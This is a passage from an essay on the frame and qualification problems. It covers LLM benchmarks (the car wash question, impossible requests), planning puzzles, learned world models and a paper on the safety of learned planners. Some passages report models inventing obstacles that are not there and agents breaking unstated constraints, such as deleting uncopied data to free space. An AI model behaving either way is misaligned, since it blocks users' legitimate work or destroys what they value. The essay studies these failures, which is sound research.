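| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 24% | 0.637 |
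| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% | 0.867 |

All ten models applied a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so it would have ranked first on an ordinary test, but it ranked fourth when the versions with and without the condition both counted. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

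Sixteen of the 100 pairs are of the car wash type, and the models differ greatly on them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the need for the object every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 in 96% of answers, GPT-5.4 in 47% and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

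Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. This conclusion is fair for GPT-5.4 but seems too strong for the four models at or near 100%. But they note that the original question had become famous by then, so some models may have seen it in training.

Tests on the pairs also cast doubt on prompts as a remedy. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four of the models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into the steps or resources it needs. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable gain, 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 when asked to break down the goal. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions barely changed its accuracy where a condition applied, and made it apply absent conditions about five percentage points more often.

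When a fourth prompt told the models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing, DeepSeek R1 applied absent conditions 31 points more often. These models had less room to improve than Sonnet 4.5, which began at 0% in Jo's test, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. But nobody has checked whether the STAR steps would also lead a model to tell someone to drive 100 metres for a gift card.

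Models used as graders can make the same mistake. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 notes on the hidden condition and had it grade other models' answers, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions wrong. Without the notes, it graded every answer correctly. A benchmark that relies on such a grader could report far more of these errors than the tested models made.

### Invented preconditions

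Models make similar errors when they reason about actions in simple simulated worlds. *ProRAC*, the 2025 study that relates models' mistakes to the frame, ramification and qualification problems, listed each action's preconditions in the prompt, so a model that ignored one was breaking a stated rule. But models also added preconditions of their own, and so judged some possible actions to be impossible. GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model in the study, did this most.

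The study also found models changing the state of objects unrelated to an action. This error is closer to the frame problem than the study's other examples, because the model fails to carry over facts that stay the same. The paper gives no counts for these errors, and its three models date from 2024, so it cannot show how common the errors are or whether newer models still make them.

In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) tested models in May and September 2024 on the standard missionaries and cannibals puzzle and 16 variations that McCarthy suggested in 1998. In one variation, for example, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. In another there is an oar on each bank, and in a third a missionary can walk on water. GPT-4 solved three of the 17 versions, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering,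 solved seven.

Most of the wrong plans from the first three models let cannibals outnumber missionaries, which the puzzle explicitly forbids, so they are little evidence of how the models handle unstated conditions. The errors of o1-preview are more relevant. It declared eight versions impossible, but five of them had solutions, including the one in which a missionary walks on water. McCarthy's dunce made the opposite mistake of proposing ways across the river that the puzzle never offered. o1-preview may have assumed restrictions that were not there, or it may only have searched badly. Ishay and Lee could not tell how it reached its conclusions, because OpenAI did not show users the model's full reasoning.

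They have more direct evidence from a second method, in which o1-preview translates a puzzle into formal rules and a separate program searches for the solution. As part of this, the model wrote down common knowledge that the puzzle omits, such as that crossing the river changes where the boat is. McCarthy had struggled to state such knowledge by hand in 1977. Across 30 puzzles, counting some unrelated to the river, the finished programs contained 25 faults in their rules:

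- In 12 cases, a necessary rule was missing.
- In eight, a rule misrepresented something in the puzzle.
- In five, a rule imposed a restriction that the puzzle did not contain.

In the version where only one missionary and one cannibal can row, for example, the model added a rule that the two rowers could not be in the boat together. The model omitted rules more often than it invented them, whereas Li and colleagues found the reverse in everyday questions. The two results are hard to compare, because a translation into logic needs dozens of rules, any of which the model may omit, while Li and colleagues offered a choice between two actions.

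### Knowing a condition without applying it

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may lack the information that the car has to be there, or it may have the information and fail to use it. Having the information here only means that the model supplies the condition when asked in another way. A reminder can help only a model that has the information.

Jo's results favour the view that the model contains the information that the car must be at the car wash. A leading question was nearly always enough to correct the answer, and about a tenth of the wrong answers in the February study mentioned this condition but still recommended walking. One of them recommended driving the car through the wash bay on arrival. In the follow-up, seven of the 20 answers under the second applicant's profile mentioned the condition, but only two of those seven counted as recommending driving. The curves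 of Li and colleagues also support this view, because the car wash lowered the score for walking in all seven models. That effect would be hard to explain if the models contained no information that the car mattered.

Models also do well when a prompt explicitly asks them what is relevant. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (June 2025), Oka gave 13 models a prompt meant to capture the frame problem. The model acts as a city guide and receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the route. Oka ran the prompt five times per model and scored the answers on six criteria.

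Several of the commercial models scored consistently high, while results varied among the open models, which were all very small. Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to respond to the frame problem. The test is too easy to give this much support, because its one prompt lists the candidate facts and tells the model to sort them. Fodor asked how a system picks out relevant facts from everything it knows, without being given a list. The car wash question comes closer to Fodor's, because it gives no sign that anything is missing.

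The largest study of the distinction appeared in July 2026. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, hidden among numbers that invite calculation. Someone might want to carry water with a slotted spoon, refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A correct response points out the impossibility and does not produce a plan. They tested 12 models, including these:

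| Model | Objected and did not comply | Noticed the problem but complied | Complied without objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 37.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |

The middle column gives the clearest evidence that models have knowledge they do not apply. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but complied in 44% of its answers, more often than it objected. The last column probably includes some similar cases. Wu and colleagues also describe answers in which a model identifies the problem only after focusing on the numbers. Their other figures imply that about 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers were of this type, but the three columns already add up to nearly 100%, so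 these answers are probably counted in one of them.

Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already failed on, so the percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The percentages also depend heavily on the kind of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model in the paired questions but objected to only 14.4% of these requests. Choosing between two offered actions is easier than telling a user that the whole request makes no sense.

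Wu and colleagues then took the answers in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked those models about the same facts without the surrounding task. Each model answered correctly in over 90% of these cases. They conclude that the failure comes from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. For these cases that is unsurprising, since the models had already shown that they recognised the problem. They did not re-ask the cases in which a model complied without objecting, where the knowledge might really be absent.

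Wu and colleagues also tried three system prompts that tell a model to check whether a request is feasible. All three raised the share of correct responses for both models they tested. But every request in their set is impossible, so a model that objected to all of them would have scored 100%. This matters because, on the paired questions, some of the prompts that Li and colleagues tried led models to report obstacles that were not there.

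The evidence supports the view that language models can fail to apply familiar facts they have learned, such as that a car wash needs a car or that a slotted spoon leaks. It is much weaker for less familiar facts, and for the many answers that gave no sign that the model had detected the unstated condition.

### Newer models and agents

Stronger models do better on these tests, though the newest ones tested still fail often. Claude Opus 4.7 objected to the impossible requests about ten percentage points more often than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 about four points more often than GPT-5.4. On the paired questions, the best models almost never miss a condition, and most of their errors come from applying conditions that are absent. None of these studies tested models released after July 2026, so they do not show how the strongest models of that autumn would do.

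The car wash question also differs from most cases of unstated constraints because a model can find the mistake by checking its plan against the stated goal, since walking there does not get the car clean. This is probably why stating the task first helps. A plan to free 20 GB by deleting the payroll records would pass the same check, because the deletion does not contradict anything in the request.

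The benchmark by Huang and colleagues tests agents on requirements of this second sort. The agents usually broke constraints that the instructions left out, although they could follow them when told. But the benchmark cannot distinguish an agent that could not have guessed a constraint from one that could have inferred it but did not.

An experimenter could find out by using both methods from the question-and-answer studies. After each breach, the experimenter would ask the agent, without the surrounding task, whether the user was likely to object. The experimenter would also run a matched version of each task in which the user would not mind the same action, to see whether the agent had become careful or had merely stopped doing things.

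## Have learned world models dissolved the two problems?

The language models in those tests learned about cars from text, without being given axioms. World models learn more directly how the world changes, by predicting the next state or observation from the current one and an action. To predict well, a world model has to capture both what an action leaves unchanged and what can prevent the action from working. Learning may therefore seem to have eliminated the frame and qualification problems without anyone solving them.

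### Persistence without axioms

To build a world model, researchers collect many records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring its predictions closer to what happened. In most records, nearly everything stays the same from one moment to the next, so the model learns to reproduce what doesn't change. *ResWAM* (2026) reports that the average similarity between present and future frames was 0.960 in one set of robot tasks and 0.823 in another, on a scale where 1 means no difference.

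A learned world model contains no sentence stating that the walls keep their colour. Its weights cover every object and action at once, so nobody has to write frame axioms. But a model that predicts the whole next state has to produce every fact afresh and may get each one slightly wrong. STRIPS cannot make this error because it leaves a fact unchanged unless the action's description mentions it.

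Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, propose a model that copies by default. For each object *i* with position *p*ᵢ, the prediction is

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *p*ᵢ(*t*) + *g*ᵢ Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the movement that the model predicts for the object, and *g*ᵢ is a gate, which is 1 if the model expects the object to change and 0 if it does not. Suppose three boxes stand in a row and a robot pushes the first one 4 cm to the right. With invented figures, in centimetres:

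| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before the push | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| True position afterwards | 14 | 30 | 50 |
| Prediction without gates | 13.5 | 30.6 | 49.2 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction with gates | 13.5 | 30 | 50 |

Both models predict the wrong position for the box that moved, but only the model without gates also misplaces the other two. If it repeated those errors for 20 steps, it would put box 2 at 42 cm and box 3 at 34 cm, so two boxes that nobody touched would have changed places in its predictions.

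The gates are a learned version of the list of changes in a STRIPS action, and they can fail in the same way. If the robot kept pushing until box 1 hit box 2, but the gate for box 2 stayed at 0, the model would predict that box 2 stayed where it was, like the spoon in the teacup.

Thakkar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated tabletop with three to eight boxes. The results table gives the average error in the boxes' positions and angles.

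| Model | 5 boxes, 1 step | 5 boxes, 20 steps | 8 boxes, 1 step | 8 boxes, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every box afresh | 0.319 | 1.097 | 0.329 | 1.170 |
| Uses gates | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.071 | 0.182 |
| Assumes that nothing moves | 0.107 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.108 |

The gates greatly reduce the error, but nearly all of the gain is on boxes that stayed still. With three boxes, the error on the still ones fell from 0.211 to 0.001. On boxes that moved, the gated model did hardly better than assuming they had stayed still (0.466 against 0.470 with eight boxes), and over 20 steps it did worse overall than assuming that nothing ever moves. Thakkar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their model detects change well. The model is also tiny and receives exact positions instead of images, so the figures show how the mechanism works but provide little evidence about large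 models.

Predicting only the change has also spread to robots that work from images. *DeltaWAM* (2026) describes a controller that predicts one compact token for what will change. In its tests, this guided the robot better than predicting the full future scene.

### Objects that go out of sight

McCarthy and Hayes assumed their program already had the facts it needed. A video model has only pictures, so an object that leaves the view persists in its predictions only if the model keeps a record of it.

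In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, does this. They rendered clips of a ball crossing a patterned background, hid the strip of the picture along which it was moving, and had the model predict the contents of the strip from the rest of the clip. They then recorded whether the prediction was closer to a version of the clip where the ball carries on or one where it vanishes.

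For the middle of the three model sizes, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes at first, but in 0% about a quarter of a second later. The models did better when the ball had stopped before it went out of sight, but from half a second onwards they still kept it in only 13% to 41% of scenes on average, depending on their size. Copying the last view would have kept it in 97% to 98%.

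V-JEPA 2 has one part that encodes what it sees and another that predicts what it cannot see. When a box closed over the ball, the encoding still showed what was inside for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip, but the prediction showed the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The result depends partly on the set-up. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the model's original training, the middle-sized model kept a moving ball in its predictions for about a second, though the other two sizes still lost it.

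Further training can give the model the missing assumption, but which assumption it learns depends on the kind of training. After training on natural videos with part of the picture hidden until the end, the model kept a hidden stationary ball in its predictions for the whole clip. It kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but 0.8 seconds after the ball disappeared, 77% of its predictions were closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible. The model had learned that hidden things stay where they were, when it should have learned that moving things keep moving. This is McCarthy's difficulty with the two chairs again, because "everything else stays the same" implies a stopped ball if the fluent is position and a moving ball if the fluent is velocity.

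The hardest case was a ball inside a moving container. V-JEPA 2 lost track of the ball, and so did Cosmos-Predict1, an NVIDIA model that could track a stationary hidden object for over two seconds. Dennett's robot R1 made the same mistake when it failed to realize that pulling its wagon would also move the bomb on it.

Xie and Alanwar corrected this for simple scenes by training only the predicting part on synthetic containers. After 3,000 steps, the share of scenes in which it kept the ball rose from 5% to 100%. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) are attempting something similar on a much larger scale, with 1.5 million training examples from 150 hand-designed scene generators. People don't write frame axioms in this approach, but they still decide which kinds of persistence the scenes show.

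Success on a standard test does not show that a model has learned what its training was meant to teach. After the container training, the middle-sized model's score on IntPhys, a test of whether models find impossible events surprising, rose from 84.2% to 93.3%, but it rose just as much after comparable training without containers.

### Minutes instead of seconds

Interactive video models generate a scene as the user steers a camera through it. If a user walks out of a kitchen and back in, the kitchen should be the same. *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent explore the worlds that ten such models generate, in more than 1,600 runs of up to three minutes. An AI model that can interpret images then gave scores out of ten for memory, meaning whether places looked the same when seen again, and for whether objects and scenes changed sensibly.

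| Model | Memory | Sensible change |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 5.92 | 4.24 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 6.31 | 3.29 |
| DreamX-World | 5.87 | 5.17 |
| AlayaWorld | 6.53 | 4.41 |

AlayaWorld had the best memory of the ten models, and DreamX-World had the best score for change. The newer versions in the table have much better memory of places than their predecessors, but they have improved less, or not at all, at changing only what should change. Wang and colleagues describe objects that split, vanish or duplicate, and static objects that move along with the camera. When the camera returned to a place from a new direction, the models often generated an entirely different scene.

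Wang and colleagues also report that on short returns the models tend to keep the layout of a place but lose its texture. Their scores do not support this as a general pattern, because all ten models scored higher for texture than for layout.

Other recent assessments agree. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) tests more than ten models on over 1,000 cases lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and none was reliable on every measure. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) calls minute-long runs promising and hour-long ones an open problem.

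*Programmable World Model* (2026) attributes this failure to training, which mostly rewards these models for plausible-looking images and doesn't explicitly require a lasting record of what exists. It proposes a separate program that keeps and updates the official state of the world, while the video model only draws the result. This is a partial return to STRIPS, which also kept an explicit list of current facts, and someone must again decide what goes into that state.

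### Obstacles that rarely occur

A world model has no list of qualifications. If its training data includes enough engines that failed because of blocked tail pipes, it will predict the next such failure without a rule for that case. But most obstacles are rare, so training teaches the model little about them.

*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026), on systems that learn to find their way through cities from web videos, expresses this as a sum. If *p*(*z*) is how often a kind of situation *z* occurs and *r*(*z*) is the model's average error in it, then the average error overall is

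*R* = Σ *p*(*z*) *r*(*z*)

Suppose an obstacle occurs in one case in 1,000 and the model always gets that case wrong, while it gets 2% of all other cases wrong. Its overall error rate is 2.098%. Learning the obstacle perfectly would lower this to 1.998%, but so would reducing the error on ordinary cases from 2% to 1.9%. Training that minimises average error therefore rewards the two improvements about equally. An obstacle that never occurs in the training data adds nothing to that average, however badly the model would handle it.

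In *TAILOR* (2026), Li, Hong and colleagues tested how image and video models deal with unusual tools. They paired each of 80 tasks with its usual tool, two odd tools that would work, such as a heavy book for hammering in a nail, and two that would not, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot. An unsuitable tool is a failed qualification, so a good model should show the action failing.

An AI judge found that OpenAI's video model Sora-2 passed 63% of the checks on the interaction with the usual tools, 40% with unusual but workable ones and 36% with unworkable ones. Human raters gave higher scores of 72%, 49% and 45%, which followed the same pattern. Telling Sora-2 the correct outcome in advance barely helped. The models tended to produce familiar scenes, so a sponge might slice a carrot as a knife would. Since the AI judge failed Sora-2 on over a third of the checks even with the usual tools,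 missed qualifications explain only part of its errors.

Developers can add rare cases to a model's training by hand. *M4World* (2026), which describes a model that simulates driving, reports that a given rare object often appeared in fewer than five training clips. It addresses this with a separate round of training for each rare case, in which half the clips show the object. One could likewise keep adding conditions to the premises about the telephone, one at a time, and never complete the list.

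A model can also be shown a rare case and still predict the common one. In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) simulated balls hitting a movable pillar, varying the objects' bounciness and relative weight without changing how they looked. The model was shown one collision, which revealed the rule in force, and had to predict another from a different starting position. When the rule was rare in training, an existing method's predictions drifted towards the common rule, at least in the examples the paper illustrates.

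Their own method makes the influence of frequency explicit. It chooses the rule *e* with the lowest value of

*E*ₑ − τ log *n*ₑ

where *E*ₑ measures how badly the rule explains the collision, *n*ₑ is how often it occurred in training, and τ sets how much frequency counts. If the common rule is 16 times as frequent as the rare one and τ is 1, the rare rule wins only if its *E* is lower by more than log 16, or about 2.8. With τ at 0, any advantage is enough. The method roughly halved the average error in position compared with the next-best one.

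This resembles McCarthy's default, except that someone can adjust how strong the evidence against the usual case must be. But the method depends on the demonstration. Xiao and colleagues found larger errors without one, and every rule in their simulated tests had appeared in training. A caller gets no demonstration that a page is missing from the telephone book before needing the number.

### Is "nearly always" good enough?

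One response is that useful rules have always had exceptions. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, applies this idea to the frame and qualification problems using a definition from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A rule is (1 − ε)-valid if it holds with probability at least 1 − ε in cases drawn from some fixed distribution. Successor state axioms are strictly false in the real world, because something unforeseen can always intervene. But they may well be (1 − ε)-valid for a small ε, and plans based on them are useful in ordinary circumstances even if they occasionally fail.

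Ordinary logic still works with such rules, but the possible error grows with the number of premises. If a conclusion follows from premises that fail with probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and so on, its probability of failing is at most their sum. If each of the seven premises in the telephone proof held in 99% of cases, the conclusion would hold in at least 93%. With 100 such premises, the guaranteed minimum would be zero. Juba proves that no better bound is possible without knowing more about the distribution.

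Juba also shows that a program can use such rules without writing them down. In his example, we know that the birds in an aviary fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time we notice that most of the birds don't eat fish, so we conclude that most of them fly. The program gets the observation about feeding only from the examples. A world model likewise relies on regularities that nobody has stated, though without Juba's guarantee.

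This is a good answer to the demand for a complete list of qualifications, because it replaces an impossible requirement with a measurable one. But the guarantee applies only to cases from the same distribution, and ε counts all failures equally, regardless of how serious they are.

The first limit matters most when a planner uses the model, because the planner determines which cases arise. Thakkar and colleagues tested their models with a planner that tries out many sequences of pushes and chooses the best. With a perfect simulator, it always succeeded. With either learned model, it always failed, because it evaluated situations unlike those in the training records. In those situations, the model without gates predicted that boxes would move 5 to 10 cm when nothing had touched them, and the gated model's gates stayed shut. After the models were trained on more varied data, the planner succeeded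 23% of the time with the gated model and 0% with the model without gates, compared with 15% for random pushes.

### Dissolved, moved or untouched

People who think that learning dissolves the problems hold that an agent with enough of the right experience responds to what matters without needing a list of it. Dreyfus hoped for something like this, and Latapie (2025) comes close to it in *Common Sense Is All You Need*. He defines common sense as the ability to learn in context, adapt one's reasoning and learn by interacting with an environment, starting from very little knowledge. He argues that all animals have it, so an artificial system could have it too. Such a system would recognise a stop sign half hidden by foliage without needing a rule for that case.

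Latapie does not claim that learned world models have dissolved the two problems. He thinks current systems lack common sense and that making them larger will not supply it. His argument from animals shows that some learning systems can cope with relevance, which Dennett had already granted for people making midnight snacks. It does not show that training a model to predict will produce such a system.

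A more cautious view is that the problems have moved from writing axioms to making a model generalise and covering enough cases in its training. The clearest recent statement in this direction is a survey, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), which links the frame problem to common sense, the knowledge of what usually persists and what is relevant. A model can generate a smooth video of a falling cup in which the cup passes through the table. Researchers can check for such violations using explicit rules or a simulator, but the survey holds that this covers only a testable part of common sense, and that the whole remains open-ended. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly recommends testing whether a model preserves its beliefs about things it cannot currently observe, because short-term predictions hide failures of persistence.

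Others think that learning leaves the problem untouched, because relevance is not a matter of prediction. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) describes the frame problem, in the wide sense, as a philosophical problem that cannot be reduced to a technical one, and says that neural networks only interpolate between the examples they have seen. It asserts these claims more than it argues for them.

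An experiment in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) supports this view better, though it was not meant to argue for it. The paper concerns models that predict an internal summary of the next image instead of the image itself. If little of the picture responds to the robot's actions, the model can leave the robot's tool and the objects out of its summary and still meet its training objective, because an unchanging background is easy to predict and the objective does not require the summary to include the things that matter.

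The model's summaries became usable for planning again when it was also trained to infer from them which action the robot took. So the model learned what was relevant once someone tied its training to what the robot can do. This fix has not yet restored planning in models with larger encoders.

The evidence best fits the view that the two problems have moved. With learned models, people no longer have to write frame axioms, and a model can learn a qualification that nobody has put into words. But the models still lose track of hidden objects and revert to common cases, and the repairs so far depend on people noticing which cases are missing. Fodor's question about relevance remains open, since none of these tests addresses it.

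### When the goal's author did not build the model

All of this concerns what happens when a system acts. Learned models also affect the person who gives it a goal, as Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, pointed out. People who write a planning model by hand usually write the goal with it, so they know what the model contains. Someone who uses a model learned from data has not gone through that exercise. Klassen and colleagues list six ways in which a goal can then turn out incomplete:

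- The person does not think of a side effect, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Building the model by hand might have made them think of it.
- The person misunderstands what a fluent refers to, such as how small an object must be for the model to count it as "small".
- The person does not know all the fluents in the model, and so cannot express everything they want.
- The model has no fluent for the side effect, so the goal cannot mention it directly.
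- The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on this.
- The person has no training in writing goals and expects the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

They expect the last of these to become more common as more untrained people use planners and as programs translate ordinary sentences into goals.

Learned models may also help, because they can have far more fluents than a person would write by hand. Suppose the server's owner asks for 20 GB, and the agent's model includes a fluent for whether each folder has a copy elsewhere. Even if she doesn't know that the fluent exists, the planner can detect, before it deletes anything, that its plan would destroy a folder with no copy. It can then look for another plan or ask her. Klassen and colleagues distinguished these two responses in the talk that accompanied the paper. A planner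 can handle such effects on its own, for example by changing as few fluents as possible, or ask a human which ones are harmful.

This position paper reports no experiments. In their earlier, related planning work, Klassen and colleagues wrote the models by hand and included the relevant fluents, such as the oil the truck leaves behind. A learned model helps only if it represents the things people care about, and the model that represented only the background shows that it may not. Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to train models on more of an action's effects than the goal requires.

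Asking people also has drawbacks. Klassen and colleagues discuss one method that asks the user which features are safe to change, and another that generates several different plans and lets the user pick one. The second may even avoid harms that the model cannot represent, if the user happens to know about them, but they warn that choosing among plans can take more effort than people have to spare. When a model has a large vocabulary, almost any plan changes a great many fluents, so the planner must again judge relevance to decide which few to ask about.
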